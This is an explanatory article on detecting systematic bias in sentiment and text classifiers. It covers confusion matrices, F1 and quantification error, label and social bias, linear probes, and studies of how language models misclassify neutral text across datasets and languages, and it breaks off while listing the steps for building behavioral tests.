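# Probing sentiment and text classifiers for systematic bias

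## What a systematic error in a classifier is and what probing means

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. The most familiar kind, sentiment classifiers, sort reviews, posts or survey answers into positive, negative and usually neutral. Other classifiers flag toxic comments, sort news by topic, or predict whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference.

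A systematic error is a mistake that a classifier repeats in one direction or on one kind of text. Many other mistakes are scattered, with one lukewarm review labeled positive and the next negative, and these roughly cancel out over thousands of reviews, while systematic errors do not. For example, a classifier can label nearly half of all neutral posts positive and still have a respectable overall score. Researchers find these errors and trace their causes by probing, which means testing a trained model to learn how it behaves or what it encodes.

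### From text to label

Most current text classifiers are neural language models. Such a model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. A text therefore produces one hidden state per token per layer, and the same word has different hidden states in different sentences.

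There are two common ways to get from hidden states to a label. One uses an encoder, a model such as BERT or RoBERTa that draws on the words both before and after each token. Developers fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on texts with known labels. The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* sets out the arithmetic for sentiment. A special token stands at the front of every text, and its hidden state after the last layer, a vector *h* of *d* numbers, represents the whole text. Multiplying *h* by a matrix of *d* × 3 learned weights, the classification layer, gives three raw scores called logits, one each for positive, neutral and negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all three:

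p(label) = exp(logit of that label) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

The last step is the decision rule, which turns scores into a label. It usually picks the label with the highest score. Suppose a bland sentence gets logits of 1.2 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and −0.5 for negative. Softmax gives 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, so the label is positive. If the positive logit were 0.3 lower for the same sentence, the probabilities would be 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, and the label would be neutral.

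The other way to classify text is to prompt a large language model. Models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how to use this prediction for classification. They give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities that the next token is "positive" or "negative". The more probable word is the label. These label words are ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary, so each has a logit. A prompt can also offer lettered choices, (P) for positive and (N) for negative, in which case the letters replace the label words. If the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, the method is called zero-shot.

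With two label words, the classification depends only on the margin, which is the logit of the positive label minus the logit of the negative label. Some papers call this separation. The default rule chooses positive when the margin is above zero. The rule has no neutral option, so neutral text is labeled either positive or negative, and a small constant shift in the margin determines which label most of it gets.

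### A worked example

The table below shows how an invented classifier labels 300 texts, of which 100 are truly positive, 100 neutral and 100 negative. Researchers call this kind of table a confusion matrix.

| True label | Predicted positive | Predicted neutral | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (100) | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Neutral (100) | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Negative (100) | 10 | 8 | 82 |
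| All texts (300) | 145 | 49 | 106 |

The classifier gets 90 + 35 + 82 = 207 texts right, an accuracy of 69%, but this overall figure doesn't show how much the results differ between the three classes. Recall, the share of texts truly in a class that the classifier assigns to that class, is 90% for positive and 82% for negative but only 35% for neutral. Of the 93 mistakes, 65 are on neutral texts.

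A classifier that labels every text neutral has perfect neutral recall, so recall alone can be misleading. Precision is the share of texts with a given predicted label that truly belong there. For neutral, it is 35 out of 49, or 71%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which lies closer to the lower of the two. Neutral F1 is 0.47, compared with 0.73 for positive and 0.80 for negative. Macro-F1, the plain average of the three, is 0.67.

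Researchers often report macro-F1 because accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. The chapter *Logistic Regression*, from the same textbook, gives an extreme case in which 100 of a million tweets are about a company's pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Here, though, macro-F1 is hardly more revealing than accuracy, because it averages a poor score on one class with good scores on the other two. F1 also doesn't show the direction of an error. If the 45 and the 20 in the neutral row were swapped, so that most of the misclassified neutral texts were labeled negative, accuracy, neutral recall and neutral F1 would not change.

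The bottom row shows the direction of the error. The classifier labels 48% of the texts positive, 16% neutral and 35% negative, but the true share of each is 33%. Net sentiment, the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones, is therefore +13 points instead of zero. If the 45 and the 20 were swapped, it would be about −4.

### Why the direction matters

Most users of sentiment classifiers want totals. Moreo and Sebastiani (2020), in *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, repeat an earlier argument that hardly anyone who classifies tweets cares about the sentiment of a particular tweet; they nearly always want to know the relative size of the classes. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), which describes a competition in Twitter sentiment analysis, reports the same interest in aggregates across political science, economics and market research. The simplest way to get totals is to label every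 text and count the labels, a method known as classify and count.

A second classifier is also 69% accurate, like the one above, but its errors are spread evenly, with 15.5% of each class going to each of the other two. Its expected net sentiment on the same 300 texts is zero, because the false positives and false negatives offset each other. If the true net sentiment were +20 points, they would offset only partly, and the classifier would report about +11. Evenly spread random errors therefore shrink a real difference between positive and negative opinion, but they don't create one on average when opinion is balanced.

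A larger sample does not reduce a systematic error. In a random sample of 300 texts from a balanced population, chance moves the skewed classifier's net figure by about 5 points in either direction. With 30,000 texts, chance moves it by only about half a point, but the 13-point offset remains, so the wrong figure looks more certain.

One might reply that a constant offset does no harm to a trend, since it drops out when an analyst subtracts last month's figure from this month's. That would be right if the offset were constant. It depends on the mix of texts. By the law of total probability, which Moreo and Sebastiani use to link predicted shares to true ones, the predicted positive share is

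0.90 × (true positive share) + 0.45 × (true neutral share) + 0.10 × (true negative share)

and the same holds for the negative share with 0.04, 0.20 and 0.82. Subtracting one from the other, each truly positive text adds 0.86 to net sentiment on average, each neutral text adds 0.25, and each negative text takes away 0.72. Now let neutral posts grow from a third of the total to 60%, with positive and negative posts at 20% each. True net sentiment is still zero, but the apparent figure climbs from 13 points to about 18. Had opinion soured slightly at the same time, to 18% positive and 22% negative, the apparent figure would still have risen, to about 15. An analyst would report improving sentiment in a month when it got worse.

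Classify and count can come out right by luck. For two classes, *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the one true share at which its expected error is zero:

(1 − p⁻) / (2 − p⁺ − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the recall of the class that the analyst wants to count, and p⁻ is the recall of everything else. If the worked example merges neutral and negative texts into one class, "not positive", and the two kinds are still equally common, p⁺ is 0.90, p⁻ is 0.725, and the formula gives 73%. The classifier's count of positive texts is therefore correct on average when 73% of all texts are positive. The count is too high on average when the true share is smaller, and too low when it is larger.

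The example is invented, but real classifiers make similar errors. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) reports that a model misclassified 57% of neutral comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, most often as negative. Chen, Karimi and colleagues warn in *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (2025) that misclassified neutral posts distort estimates of sentiment trends. On neutral text, the five language models they tested tended to err towards positive in one dataset and towards negative in the other, so a correction based on one source of text may increase the error on another.

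### Four things that people call bias

Papers on classifiers use the word "bias" for at least four different things, and the remedies differ.

Class skew means predicting a class more or less often than it occurs in the data. Anyone with labelled texts can check for it by counting. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models with human labels across 28 emotion categories. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B used "neutral" 12 and 14 percentage points less often than people did, while Qwen3-8B used it 16 points more often. Skew is a sign of error, but a classifier without skew can still make large errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

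Label bias is a classifier's preference for one label regardless of the text. Chen and colleagues note that language models tend to favour affirmative answers to yes/no questions, and they worded their prompts to reduce this tendency. Label bias acts like a constant that raises one label's score, or logit, for every text. (*Logistic Regression* uses "bias" differently, for the constant that a classifier ordinarily learns to add to each class's score, which is not an error in itself.) Calibration aims to correct label bias by estimating it and shifting the label scores accordingly before choosing a label.

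Other errors depend on what the text contains. Chen and colleagues show that ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, labelled a remark of surprise that tomorrow is Monday as negative, apparently because Monday is associated with work and work with displeasure. It also labelled a headline positive because of the word "courageous". Such a word is a spurious cue if it appeared with a label in the training data without justifying that label. Shifting every score by the same amount cannot correct a classifier that errs towards negative on some topics and towards positive on others.

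A classifier has a social bias when it treats texts by or about one group of people differently from texts by or about another. *Logistic Regression* recounts a 2018 experiment in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 200 sentiment systems on pairs of sentences that were identical except for a first name. Most systems assigned lower sentiment to the sentence with a common African American name. Bias can also depend on who wrote the text. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) compared 18 combinations of model and sentiment and found significantly higher error rates on men's texts in all of them.

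The four overlap. A strong label bias usually produces class skew, and a name that lowers the sentiment score is both a content cue and a social bias. But a classifier can match the true class shares perfectly and still misclassify one group's writing far more often than another's.

### Two kinds of probing

In one sense, probing a classifier means choosing inputs and observing the labels it assigns. The researcher may write sentences whose correct label is beyond dispute, or make counterfactual edits, which change one feature of a text, such as a first name, and leave the rest the same. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

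Mueller (2026), in the university lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, uses a sequence of toy classifiers to show the limits of probing. The first correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. However, it only checks for a short list of keywords and defaults to "positive" when it finds none, so it mislabels "Atrocious pacing" as positive. The second counts positive and negative words and answers "positive" unless the negative words outnumber the positive ones. It labels all three examples correctly but mislabels "It wasn't great" as positive. The third passes all of these tests, but nobody can tell from its labels alone what rule it follows. Chosen inputs can therefore prove that a classifier fails, and on what, but not that it works for the right reasons.

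Both toy rules also have a label bias that is visible in their code. The keyword list has a default label, and the word counter resolves ties as positive, so it labels a neutral sentence with no sentiment words as positive. A neural network has no such line of code to read, so researchers use the other kind of probing and examine the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

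The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to test whether they contain some property. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) traces the technique to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. *Tutorial*, a guide to probes, gives a hypothetical example in which a probe takes the 768 numbers of one hidden state at layer 8 for the sentence "This movie was terrible" and returns "negative" with 98% confidence. This would show that the information is present at layer 8, but not that the model uses it. Mueller adds that a probe with too much capacity can learn the task itself and so appear to find information the model never encoded. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can perform an ablation, in which they remove a component or direction from the activations and see whether the output changes.

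### Where the fault can lie

The invented classifier labeled 45 neutral texts as positive. The fault could lie in any of three places, and the confusion matrix would be the same in each case.

The labels in the data may be wrong. Perhaps many of those texts are mildly positive and the annotators were strict, or the annotators disagreed. *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) examined 68 texts that its zero-shot models commonly misclassified, about 65% of which were labeled neutral, and attributed 60% of the 68 cases to subjective annotation. Researchers can test for this directly by having people relabel the disputed texts without seeing either the old label or the model's. A linear probe helps little here because researchers train it on the same doubtful labels.

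The error may instead arise because the model's hidden states for neutral and positive texts are too similar to tell apart. If a linear probe can separate neutral from positive on texts it has not seen, the hidden states contain the information and the error arises later in the model. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Counterfactual edits show which words change the output, and ablation tests whether a particular direction in the hidden states carries their effect.

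Alternatively, the hidden states may separate the classes well while the decision rule puts the threshold in the wrong place. A label bias in the scores has the same effect, since adding a constant to the margin is the same as moving the threshold. A researcher can easily test for this by giving the model an input with no content and seeing which label scores highest, or by moving the threshold on labelled texts and counting how many of the 45 return to neutral while truly positive texts stay positive.

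Published results are not always enough to distinguish the three. To test rival explanations, Chen and colleagues used models fine-tuned on each dataset as a baseline for noisy annotation, and varied the prompt to check whether its wording caused the errors. They found that errors on neutral text correlate with particular categories of words, and concluded that the cause is most likely a learned association inside the models, though they grant that the correlation does not establish causation. A flat preference for "positive" could also produce a similar correlation, because it would first misclassify the neutral texts whose words already lean positive. Telling the two apart requires the scores, and preferably the hidden states, but many commercial models return only the final answer.

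## Which classes models get wrong, across datasets and languages

In many tests with three classes, prompted language models misclassify neutral texts most often. Chen and colleagues counted how many neutral texts each model labeled positive or negative. They used 7,323 tweets that annotators had labeled neutral for SemEval-2017, a research competition, and 12,748 neutral comments from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels.

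The study tested five models zero-shot. Each model classified every text as −1, 0 or 1 six times, using prompts that combined two wordings with three orders of the label names. The baseline for each dataset was an encoder fine-tuned on that dataset. The table gives the percentage of neutral texts that each model misclassified.

| Model | Tweets: as positive | Tweets: as negative | Tweets: total | Reddit: as positive | Reddit: as negative | Reddit: total |
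|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 14.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 17.1 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 10.6 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 86.2 |

Even GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five models, misclassified neutral tweets more than twice as often as the baseline. The direction of the errors changed with the dataset. On tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama and Gemma erred mostly towards positive, DeepSeek's errors were evenly split, and GPT-4 Turbo leaned slightly negative. The paper's text, however, describes all five as leaning positive on tweets. On Reddit comments, all five erred mostly towards negative.

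Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call polarity association bias, a stereotyped link between a word or situation and a sentiment. They say a model learns such links in pre-training and applies them even to neutral text. They suggest that the direction reversed because the two datasets use different words. Negative emotion words make up about 3.0% of a neutral Reddit comment on average, but only 1.4% of a neutral tweet. However, positive emotion words are also more common on Reddit, at 3.2% against 2.2%, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

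The error totals varied little when the prompt was reworded, with a standard deviation of only about 4 to 6 points. But all six prompts used 0 as the code for neutral, so a bias against answering "0" could have raised the errors on both datasets, though it could not explain why the errors were in opposite directions.

The exact error rates are less certain than the ranking of the classes. On a separate sample of 3,000 tweets, 1,000 per class, the researchers found that neutral was the weakest class for all three models, with an F1 of 0.73 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa, 0.59 for Llama 3 and 0.54 for GPT-4. But an F1 of 0.59 requires a recall of at least 42%, so Llama 3 misclassified at most 58% of the neutral tweets in this sample, compared with 75.7% for Llama 3.1 in the main experiment. The model version or the prompts may explain the difference.

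### What counts as neutral

The neutral class is harder to define than positive or negative. Karakaş and Şimşek (*Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, 2026) note that it combines factual description, mixed sentiment, weak feeling and borderline cases. One neutral review in their Turkish shopping data advises buyers to order a larger size because the fit is tight, and rates the quality as middling.

Datasets also define neutral differently. Financial PhraseBank labels sentences from financial news by the news's likely effect on a company's share price. The instructions in *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026) define a sentence as neutral if it has no clear effect or if opposing signals balance, so a sentence can be gloomy in tone and still neutral. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues instead gave annotators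 of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, a separate label for mixed sentiment, then left the mixed tweets out of the classification task.

Neutral text also has few characteristic words. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* scored 28 emotion categories by how clearly a text's wording reveals its label. Love and gratitude were among the five clearest categories, and neutral was among the five least clear. The correlation across texts between the models' choices and people's averaged 0.47 for the five clearest categories and 0.19 for the five least clear.

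People also disagree about which sentences are neutral. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, had two annotators independently label 5,614 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. Where both gave a sentiment label, they chose opposite sentiments for only 2.4% of sentences. But the first annotator labeled 45.0% of the sentences neutral, and the second labeled 29.5% neutral. Of the 1,934 sentences that the second annotator labeled positive, the first labeled 906 neutral.

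In the Setswana data, annotators disagreed most often over whether a tweet was neutral or negative. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted 1,448 such disagreements between pairs of annotators, compared with 420 between neutral and positive. They attribute this to indirect and ironic political commentary, in which a statement of fact can also be a criticism. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.98 for tweets that all three annotators labeled within the same minute and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. It was only slightly lower for longer tweets than for shorter ones, so some of the disagreement probably came from how the annotators worked rather than from the tweets.

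Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty by leaving texts out. Baral and colleagues dropped 1,704 sentences because annotators disagreed on their sentiment. Most of these disagreements involved the neutral label, so the benchmark is a poor test of the boundary between neutral and positive, as they acknowledge. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, treated one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and excluded three-star reviews.

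Keeping three-star reviews and labeling them neutral does not work well either. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa classifier had a neutral F1 of only 0.138 on app reviews when three stars stood for neutral, because many three-star reviews have clearly positive or negative wording. The classifier's neutral F1 was 0.539 when measured against labels from human coders.

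Removing neutral examples from an evaluation makes models look more accurate and can change their ranking. On the Turkish reviews, BERTurk, a fine-tuned encoder, was 84% accurate with three classes, ahead of the prompted models Qwen3 32B at 77% and Magibu 11B at 72%. When Karakaş and Şimşek removed the reviews whose correct label was neutral, all three models scored between 90% and 91%. Almost all of BERTurk's remaining errors were positive or negative reviews that it had labeled neutral. The prompted models had seldom used that label, which hurt their accuracy little once no neutral reviews were left.

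### How one charged word changes the label

Neutral text is easy to misclassify because its score lies between two cutoffs, so a shift in either direction can change the label. Suppose a simplified classifier gives each text a score between −1 and 1 and labels scores above 0.2 positive, scores below −0.2 negative, and the rest neutral. "The hospital opened a new ward on Monday" scores 0.05 and is neutral. "The hospital opened a new cancer ward on Monday" is just as factual, but the word "cancer" lowers the score by 0.3 to −0.25, so the label becomes negative. If a grateful letter about the same ward started at 0.8, the word would lower its score to 0.5, which is still positive.

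A downward shift of 0.3 moves every neutral text that scores below 0.1 out of the middle band, and a downward shift of more than 0.4 moves all neutral texts out. An upward shift can also move neutral text out of the band, but only a downward shift can cause positive text to be misclassified.

Some tools have a much narrower neutral band. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* used cutoffs of −0.05 and 0.05 for VADER, which scores text with a sentiment dictionary on a scale from −1 to 1, so the neutral band is only a twentieth of the scale.

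The model may give "cancer" too much weight, which would be a polarity association bias, or the neutral band may be too narrow. A narrow band would also produce mostly positive errors on one dataset and mostly negative errors on another if neutral texts lean positive in the first and negative in the second.

Some evidence suggests that the boundary matters. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, recognized 37% of neutral German tweets, and 51% when the prompt included a single example of a neutral tweet. One example is unlikely to have changed the model's associations with hundreds of words, but it could easily have made the model use the neutral label more often.

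### What the correlations with words show

Chen and colleagues' evidence for learned associations comes from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work and anger. For each category, they calculated the percentage of a text's words that belong to it:

score = 100 × (number of words in the category) / (number of words in the text)

They set aside texts with no words in the category, sorted the remaining neutral texts by score, and grouped them into up to 50 intervals, which were wider at higher scores. They dropped groups with fewer than ten texts. They then calculated the share of texts in each group that a model labeled positive, assigned that share to every text in the group, and correlated it with the texts' scores. They did the same for negative labels.

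Many of the correlations were strong. Gemma's errors towards positive correlated at 0.74 with the score for leisure words, and DeepSeek's errors towards negative correlated at 0.77 with the score for work words. For most categories, the correlation had the same sign in both datasets. Religious words were one exception. When their share was higher, Gemma made more errors towards negative on tweets but fewer on Reddit comments.

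These figures overstate how well words predict individual errors. Every text in a group receives the group's average error rate, which removes the variation within the group. A correlation of 0.74 therefore means that groups with more leisure words had higher average error rates, not that leisure words predict well whether Gemma will misclassify a particular tweet.

The score also depends on text length. One leisure word gives a score of 10 in a ten-word text but only 5 in a twenty-word text. When most texts contain only one word from a category, a high score mainly indicates a short text, which may be harder to classify because it has less context. This would not explain why the direction of the errors differs between categories, but it could inflate the correlations.

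The correlations don't show that the words cause the errors, either. Tweets about leisure may also contain exclamation marks, praise or invitations, any of which could move a model towards a positive label. Counterfactual edits are a more direct test of causation.

### Whether the labels are to blame

Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned encoders to check whether the neutral labels were wrong. Random labeling errors would cause errors for every model, because no model can predict them. RoBERTa disagreed with 27.3% of the neutral labels on tweets. Some of those disagreements were presumably its own mistakes, so random labeling errors should account for no more than roughly that share. The prompted models' error rates were 35 to 63 points higher.

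However, the comparison does not rule out a consistent difference in standards between the annotators and the prompted model. If annotators call mildly positive tweets neutral, an encoder trained on their labels learns to do the same, but a prompted model has not been trained on them. The prompted model would then have a high error rate even though its labels were defensible.

The two Nepali annotators show how large this effect can be. One labeled about 2,220 sentences neutral, and the other labeled 906 of those positive. If the first annotator's labels were the answer key, the second would have misclassified at least 41% of the neutral sentences, even though both had the same instructions. That error rate is well above the fine-tuned baseline's and not very far below GPT-4 Turbo's 62.5% on English tweets.

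Texts on which all annotators agree offer a fairer test. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* measured the distance between the distributions of people's and models' emotion labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On comments with full agreement, the distance was 0.10 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GoEmotions and between 0.31 and 0.56 for four prompted models. The test covers all the emotions, not only neutral, but it indicates that disputed labels do not fully explain the models' errors.

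### Fine-tuned models on unfamiliar text

A model fine-tuned on one dataset can do much worse on another. When Chen and colleagues tested the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SemEval tweets on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, its error rate on neutral text rose from 27.3% to 57.2%, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 35 points to 14. The increase in errors came from neutral texts that it labeled negative, whose share rose from 13.0% to 43.2%. The share that it labeled positive hardly changed, at 14.3% on tweets and 14.0% on Reddit comments.

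RoBERTa's errors also correlated more strongly with word categories on the new dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had suppressed the associations from pre-training without removing them, so they reappeared on unfamiliar text. But RoBERTa had also learned where SemEval's annotators draw the line between neutral and negative. If GoEmotions' annotators are more tolerant of blunt or critical comments, that alone would make RoBERTa err towards negative. It would also make the five prompted models err towards negative, which they did. An encoder fine-tuned on GoEmotions misclassified only 21.0% of that dataset's neutral comments, so its annotators' standard was consistent enough to learn.

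On other kinds of text, a fine-tuned model can label too many examples neutral instead. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, the RoBERTa classifier labeled 89 app reviews neutral, while human coders labeled 41. Its F1 of 0.539 for the neutral class implies that it found about 35 of those 41 but also mislabeled about 54 others as neutral, many of them mildly positive or negative.

Specialized training helps on text from the same field. On 4,846 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports a neutral F1 of 0.91 for FinBERT, an encoder for financial text, and 0.60 for RoBERTa. Part of such a lead may come from earlier training on the test data. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) caution that several finance models had already been trained on Financial PhraseBank, and two of those scored above 99% on it. *Information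 Flow and Market Risk* (2026) reports a neutral F1 of only 0.69 for another financial encoder, ModernFinBERT, which labeled 349 of 1,698 neutral texts bearish and 191 bullish.

### Newer models

The five models that Chen and colleagues prompted are all old by late-2026 standards, and current models do much better on at least some neutral text. Baral and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro zero-shot on 479 Nepali sentences, 167 of them neutral. Macro-F1 was between 0.88 and 0.90, about the same as for the best fine-tuned encoders. Claude made about 52 errors. Even if all of them were on neutral sentences, it would have misclassified only 31% of those sentences, half of GPT-4 Turbo's rate on English tweets.

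Both annotators agreed on these sentences, so the hardest neutral cases were missing. The Setswana benchmark kept tweets on which only two of three annotators agreed. The best model there, GPT-5, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 with a few worked examples in the prompt. The lower score may reflect the disputed labels, but Setswana also appears much less often than English in training text.

Tests on GoEmotions suggest that newer models still lean towards negative labels, as those of 2023 and 2024 did. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* found that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all overused "disapproval", by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "annoyance", by about 10. The first two models date from 2025 and 2026, but both are small, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

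### When neutral is the strongest class

A model can do better on neutral text than on positive or negative text. Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026), in *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, tested models on 371 mentions of national and regional groups in Slovene newspapers from around 1900. GaMS3-12B, a model adapted to Slovene, had an F1 of 0.79 for neutral, 0.48 for negative and 0.34 for positive.

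But 287 of the 371 mentions were neutral. Always answering "neutral" would have given an accuracy of 77% and a neutral F1 of 0.87, better than the model's 70% and 0.79. GaMS3-12B was also clearly skewed towards negative. Its precision and recall imply that it labeled about 94 mentions negative, when only 44 were. It misclassified about 75 neutral mentions, at least three quarters of them as negative.

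F1 depends heavily on how common a class is. A classifier that labels 70% of neutral texts and 15% of all other texts as neutral has a neutral F1 of 0.70 if a third of the texts are neutral. The same classifier's F1 rises to 0.80 if 77% are neutral and falls to 0.31 if only 5% are. This helps to explain the results of *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan* (2026), in which a fine-tuned encoder had an F1 of 0.97 for positive, 0.94 for negative and only 0.56 for neutral. Neutral reviews made up just 4–5% of the data.

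Average error can be misleading for the same reason. In *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026), 84.1% of the human ratings were close to neutral. A rule that gave every passage a neutral score had a lower average error than any of the models, even though it could not detect sentiment.

Recall does not change with the class mix in this way, so it is better for comparing results across datasets. Several research groups tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Where they published only F1, the table gives the lowest recall compatible with it.

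| Texts | Source | Neutral recall of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish shopping reviews | Karakaş and Şimşek | 16% |
| English Reddit comments | Chen and colleagues | 22% |
| English tweets | Chen and colleagues | 24% |
| Slovene newspapers | Dobranić and colleagues | at least 37% |
| English financial news | *Can News Predict the Market?* | at least 73% |

The prompts differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the texts. Still, a model that misses five out of six neutral reviews in one setting recognizes about three quarters or more of neutral sentences in another. Financial news may be easier because "neutral" has a fairly concrete meaning there and many sentences just report facts. A single figure for how well Llama handles neutral text would hide most of this variation.

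### No common direction

On the Turkish reviews, the models tended to err towards the positive label. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 70% of the neutral reviews positive, and Magibu 11B labeled 61% positive. Neutral reviews made up 23% of the test set, but Llama labeled only 6.0% of all reviews neutral, and Magibu only 3.5%. Karakaş and Şimşek had removed common function words from the reviews beforehand. If these included words such as "but", their removal may have made some mixed reviews harder to recognize.

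In French, larger and newer models erred in the opposite direction. Rajiv and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 250 positive and 250 negative product reviews, with no neutral option. All three classified 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly, but only 93.6%, 91.6% and 94.4% of the positive ones. Between 67% and 79% of the misclassified positive reviews contained words such as *mais* ("but") or *problème*. These typically came from satisfied customers who mentioned a defect, so the models also made errors here on the kind of mixed text that would be labelled neutral in other datasets.

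GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all leaned negative on the French reviews, but general pessimism is unlikely to be the cause. When *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested how models estimate the chances of good and bad outcomes, Claude was pessimistic but the other two were optimistic.

On Japanese reviews, Rajiv and colleagues found no significant difference in the three large models' accuracy between positive and negative reviews, and they conclude that the bias is language-specific. The evidence for this is weak, because all three models were also slightly less accurate on positive reviews in Japanese, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, and the samples are too small to show that the gaps in the two languages really differ.

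The result for mDeBERTa, a much smaller encoder, is clearer. The model was equally accurate on positive and negative reviews in French, but in Japanese it classified 92.4% of positive reviews correctly and only 84.4% of negative ones. Nearly all the negative reviews it missed expressed criticism indirectly or began with praise, for example by complimenting the design before describing how the product failed. The large models classified more than four fifths of these reviews correctly.

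Differences between languages can also have a purely technical cause. The default settings of NepBERTa, a Nepali encoder, delete many vowel signs before the text reaches the model. When Baral and colleagues restored them, macro-F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.88. The same change worsened results for another Nepali encoder, which had been trained on text without these signs.

A difference in labels between languages is not necessarily an error. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) reports that one multilingual classifier labeled 36% of chatbot answers in English negative, but fewer than 1% of answers in seven other languages. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the classifier treats English differently or the English answers were more negative.

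Some models overuse the neutral label. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models often labeled Bengali social media posts neutral even when the posts contained signs of sentiment. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found a similar pattern in tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. Three open models used the label for no stance too often and labeled only 28% to 44% of the tweets as opposed, so an analyst who relied on them would have reported that opponents were a minority.

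*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* separates this kind of error from confusion between positive and negative. Its data are 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social media platform on which authors tag posts with their own mood. A valence error occurs when a classifier labels a post with a negative mood positive, or the reverse. A salience error occurs when it labels a post with either kind of mood neutral. The two rates are

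valence error = opposite labels / (opposite labels + correct labels)

salience error = neutral labels / (neutral labels + correct labels)

If a classifier labels a third of sad posts negative, a third neutral and a third positive, the salience and valence error rates are both 50%, even though two thirds of the labels are wrong. The difference between men's and women's posts was larger for salience errors than for valence errors, so men's emotions were especially likely to go undetected.

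Such a difference can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose women and men express a mood equally often, but a classifier misses it in 30% of the women's posts that express it and 35% of the men's. Women will then appear to express the mood about 8% more often (70/65 ≈ 1.08). The false difference exceeded 10% in 48% of the tested combinations of model and mood.

A mood tag describes how the author felt, though, which the post may not show. If a sad person writes a neutral sentence, a classifier that labels it neutral has described the text correctly. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, human readers also misidentified the emotion the author had felt, 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. Part of the gap may therefore come from what men write rather than from how classifiers process it.

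## Testing a model with constructed and altered sentences

To test whether leisure words cause Gemma's overly positive classifications, a researcher can change only one such word in a tweet and compare the outputs. This behavioral test also works on commercial classifiers.

### How to build a test

A behavioral test takes five steps:

1. Choose a property that the classifier should handle, such as negation.
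2. Write a template with blanks, or take a real text and edit it.
3. State in advance what the label should do: stay the same, flip, or move in one direction.
4. Run the classifier on all the sentences.
5. Count the failures and note their direction.

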